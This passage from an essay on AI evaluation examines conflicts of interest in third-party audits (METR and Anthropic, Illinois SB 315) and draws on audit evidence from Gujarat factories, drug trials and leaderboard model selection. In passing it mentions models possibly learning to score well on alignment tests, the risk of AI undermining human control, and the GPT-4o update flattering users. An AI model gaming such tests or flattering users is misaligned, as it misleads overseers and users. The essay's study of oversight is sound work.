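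METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. This removed the most obvious financial pressure, but other pressures remained. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator whose purpose is to study the most advanced models would lose much of its value without that access.

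METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it concluded of the February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Its objections included the staff survey's small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic then gave METR more access. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that an evaluator must be agreeable to be invited back. But it is one relationship, at a company that advertises its concern for safety, and outsiders don't know whether METR softened other criticisms.

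Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and helps its own clients adopt Claude. It can separate its evaluators from its sales staff, as accounting firms try to do, but a damaging report on Claude would still hurt another part of its business.

Embedded evaluators have less power than bank supervisors, although Anthropic's chief executive has used a comparison with banking to explain them. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, who can order it to make changes. An evaluator invited by an AI company can only publish findings, which might embarrass the company.

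A different objection would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. If experts can reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, they need to see it rather than rely on a single evaluator's verdict.

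Cotra's argument is strongest where methods are immature. In METR's November assessment, for example, METR and Anthropic researchers were both considerably uncertain about how to interpret the redacted evidence. The argument is weaker for an impact ratio, which anyone can calculate from the same records, so a trusted auditor can report the ratio without publishing the applicants' files.

### What auditors could be required to disclose

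Readers can judge these conflicts only if evaluators report them. *Audit Cards* proposes that each evaluation report state who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The report should also justify its methods and state its assumptions and limits. For a Local Law 144 audit, this would mean explaining why the auditor did not examine age or disability, an explanation the posted summary does not have to include.

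The paper also scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered these points, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The reports did fairly well on the scope of the evaluation, averaging 1.25, and on limitations, averaging 1.30. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, which 13 reports did not cover at all, and only 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid, which 17 did not cover at all.

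Many of the 20 documents were developers' own reports, to which the question of who hired the auditor hardly applies. But all seven reports from outside organisations, including METR and the British government's institute, also scored zero on selection and payment. METR's 2026 reports are much better, since they state that the work was unpaid and describe Anthropic's rights over the text. These disclosures took METR little effort and let readers discount its conclusions if they want to.

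*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms for the contract between evaluator and developer. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any other request. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

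The developer would then publish which recommendations it had accepted and report its progress on them. This would fill the gap that the Belfer Center team found, because readers could see whether the developer had acted on a finding, rejected it or not yet decided. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board and eventually to a government body.

Had these terms applied to METR's November assessment, Anthropic would have had to explain to METR why it dropped the check on computing power. It could probably still have redacted much of the evidence, since details of research methods are sensitive by almost any definition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends that assessments cover at least three subjects: monitoring of internal AI agents, controls on those agents, and model alignment. The paper deliberately concentrates on risks from developers'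 internal use of AI, but a company that adopted only this minimum could host evaluators all year without being asked about bias, privacy or the treatment of data workers.

### Illinois's audits and a possible standards body

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. From 2028, its law, SB 315, will require these developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). One of those requirements is to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

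An auditor with access to internal records could settle questions that outsiders cannot. If a developer reports no result on a dangerous capability, the auditor may be able to see whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a bad score. An audit would also make it riskier for developers to publish a promise and then ignore it.

But a compliance audit covers only a developer's legal duties. The Illinois law, like California's SB 53, concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer could stop testing for bias and still receive a clean audit. Developers also write the frameworks they are audited against. SB 53's fines already give them an incentive to make vague promises, and annual audits could add to it unless auditors or regulators can object to the wording.

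The word "retain" also suggests that the developer will choose and pay its auditor. A trial of auditors' pay in Gujarat, India, gives reason to distrust that arrangement. Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors or limiting how long one firm can audit the same developer.

Common standards would make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. AI companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. Talks in 2026 also raised the possibility of an industry standards body.

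If an industry body set the scope of AI evaluations, a committee would make those decisions instead of individual companies. This could strengthen safety criteria that are costly for one company to adopt alone, because its rivals would bear the same cost. It could also lead companies to agree on criteria they all already pass.

One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The industry funds it, but a broker cannot choose its examiner or stop paying after a bad report, and a government agency supervises the authority. An AI standards body without those features would depend on its members' goodwill, much as METR depends on Anthropic's. Its membership would also matter, because developers, business customers and professional evaluators could agree on a long list of tests without any of them having a reason to ask about applicants with gaps in their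 employment.

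## Experiments on who pays the examiner and what must be reported

AI developers, unlike American brokers, can usually choose their examiners. To measure how this choice affects the reports, researchers would have to take it away from some firms at random and compare the results. Economists have done this with polluting factories in India. Medical researchers have studied the related questions of whether a sponsor's money affects published results and what happens when researchers must name their main outcome in advance.

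### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under 1996 rules, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

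*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more than the least accurate.

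Near the end of the trial, engineers repeated readings in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

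The engineers' visits ruled out the possibility that results clustered just below the limit because factories cleaned up only as much as the law demanded. Under ordinary audits, the engineers found 59% of particle readings above the limit, while auditors had reported only 7%. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more violations under the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

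About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were polluting less by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the factory had reason to fear the regulator.

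Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a factory that chose its own auditor could look for a lenient one. METR's unpaid work for Anthropic changed only the payment, since Anthropic still decided whom to invite and what to show them. The trial did not measure the effect of changing payment alone.

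### Company money in drug trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies for their Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

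The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of research quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the difference. The evidence on harms, which is closer to a safety evaluation, was very weak. Only four papers covered it, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made harm results look better or worse.

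The difference could also arise because companies sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved than when the same drugs were compared in a trial without that manufacturer.

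Selective publication seems to explain most of this gap. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well, but the result affected publication much less when the drug's manufacturer had no stake in the trial. Oostrom estimated that unpublished trials could account for between half and 90% of the gap, depending on how many exist. Differences in dose, trial length and patient type explained little, although sponsors may have made other design choices that the data did not record.

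If safety testing works the same way, an auditor who checks only whether a developer ran its published tests properly will miss most of the bias. The auditor would also need a list of the tests that the developer ran but did not publish.

### Choosing the outcome after seeing the results

Researchers can also bias a published trial by outcome switching, which means changing which result they present as the main one. Suppose a heart drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes in each trial. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, at least one will look better in about 40% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the results can report all of those trials as successes without inventing any data.

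Registration makes this harder, because researchers must name the main outcome publicly before they have results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

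Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall in good results. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Company involvement does not explain the fall either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or donated drugs, which should have made good results more common. The best evidence for outcome switching is that 12 of the later trials found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. Without registration, their researchers might have presented those measures as the main result.

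But registration arrived at the same time as other changes. Companies were finding fewer new heart drugs, and ordinary care may have improved, which would leave a new treatment less to add. Data on deaths from any cause give some support to this explanation. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths, compared with at most one of the later ones. Researchers cannot easily redefine death, so if that fall is real, outcome switching probably doesn't explain all of the change, but the numbers are too small to tell whether it is. Oostrom's comparison helps somewhat to separate registration from these other changes, because it covers different drugs and also finds a smaller sponsorship effect in registered trials.

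Registration has not eliminated the difference in results between sponsored trials and other trials. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding, even though journals had required registration for well over a decade by then. Some of the remaining gap may reflect better drugs, because the comparison did not hold the drugs constant.

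AI developers have many opportunities for outcome switching. A developer that runs several bias tests can decide afterwards which one to treat as its measure of bias. The hiring-tool vendor does something similar if it calculates all its ratios and then decides that its bias criterion always meant considering sex and race separately. A developer could prevent this by publishing its tests, measures and thresholds before it has any scores. The largest developers do some of this for catastrophic risks in their safety frameworks, though none of the three that Reed and colleagues examined had stated what evidence would overturn its conclusion.

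### The best of 27 language models

A developer can also keep the test fixed and choose among versions of the model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions there and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

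Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that each measured score is the true score plus random error that follows a bell curve. Each version has about a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974²⁷, or about 50%. The company's best score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high, and on average noise alone raises it by 2.0 standard deviations.

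Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the random error has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by chance.

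LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the size of the problem. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the figure of 22, because random error shrinks as votes accumulate, and four times as many votes would halve the gain. The simulations by Singh and colleagues are less reliable. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that the spread of scores behind the larger figure was arbitrary.

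LMArena also argued that any provider could test privately under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is useful. Versions do differ, so some of the gain from choosing among them is real. But the winner is the version voters like best, and the GPT-4o update showed that users can like a model for flattering them. Willison complained that LMArena's first public replies had skipped the central point, that companies could try dozens of models and leave the losing scores unpublished.

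Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Arena now marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. It also publishes a list of retired models and requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will sell.

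New votes correct for luck, because a version that won by luck has no advantage in the next round. But if Arena adds new votes to the old ones, the correction is gradual. A lucky gain of 22 points from 1,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. New votes don't correct for a company choosing a version because it suits Arena's voters, and readers still can't see how many versions the company tried.

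On a benchmark with fixed questions, a company gains less from luck when it picks its best-scoring version, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. They also found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbours on another leaderboard, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistical evidence that it was better, even if nobody had tested any hidden versions.

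These leaderboards measure usefulness and skill rather than harm, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety threshold. Suppose the hiring-tool vendor builds 27 versions, each with a true impact ratio of 0.75, and tests each on a separate sample of applicants with a random error of 0.03. The highest-scoring version will score about 0.81 and pass a threshold of 0.8. If that version were tested again on new applicants, it would most likely score near 0.75. Requiring a fresh test after the vendor has chosen its version would catch most of the error, even if the vendor never disclosed the other 26.

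### How well the evidence transfers to AI

Some parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to apply to AI than to factories. Repeat measurements there typically took place ten days after the audit, and a factory's emissions can change in that time. A saved copy of a model does not change, so a second evaluator can run the same test on exactly the same system. Two auditors calculating an impact ratio from the same records should get the same number.

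Other harms have no agreed measure. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's mental-health answers for OpenAI disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. If a second evaluator repeated that test and disagreed with the first as often, nobody could conclude that the first had been dishonest, and it would be just as hard to decide who had earned a bonus for accuracy.

Courtroom experts are a closer parallel for harms that require judgement to assess. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* recounts that Murrie and colleagues found that forensic psychologists tended to skew their scores towards the side that hired them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired can make experts feel part of a team, and that they may then unconsciously give more weight to evidence that favours their side.

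Lawyers may also hire experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most studies use records of real cases, which show that experts are partial but not why. The right reform depends on the cause. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would reduce their wish to please a client, but a developer could still choose evaluators whose sincere opinions suited it unless someone else assigned them.

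Enforcement also differs. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory, and the factories most at risk of closure cut pollution the most. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more honest auditor would give applicants better information but wouldn't require the employer to change anything. Better audits of AI systems might therefore improve reporting much more than they reduce harm.

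The Gujarat trial and the registration studies also leave open who should choose the criteria, and an honest auditor can still work from a list that omits age and disability. In Gujarat, the authorities set the list of pollutants, and the trial tested whether auditors reported them truthfully. Registration holds researchers to the outcome they named, even if patients would have cared more about another.

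Research on funding in AI has mostly counted papers and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, but it did not test whether the funding changed the results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers language technology research, takes its evidence that funders influence findings from medicine and nutrition. Neither study can show whether an evaluator would report a different bias score if someone else paid.

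A trial like Gujarat's would be difficult with the largest AI developers, because there are too few to divide into two groups. Hiring tools are a better candidate, since many vendors sell them and the impact ratio is easy to recalculate. A city could assign auditors to half of the vendors at random, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the calculations for both groups. It could also ask auditors in both groups to list any harms they thought the required audit had missed, and compare the lists.
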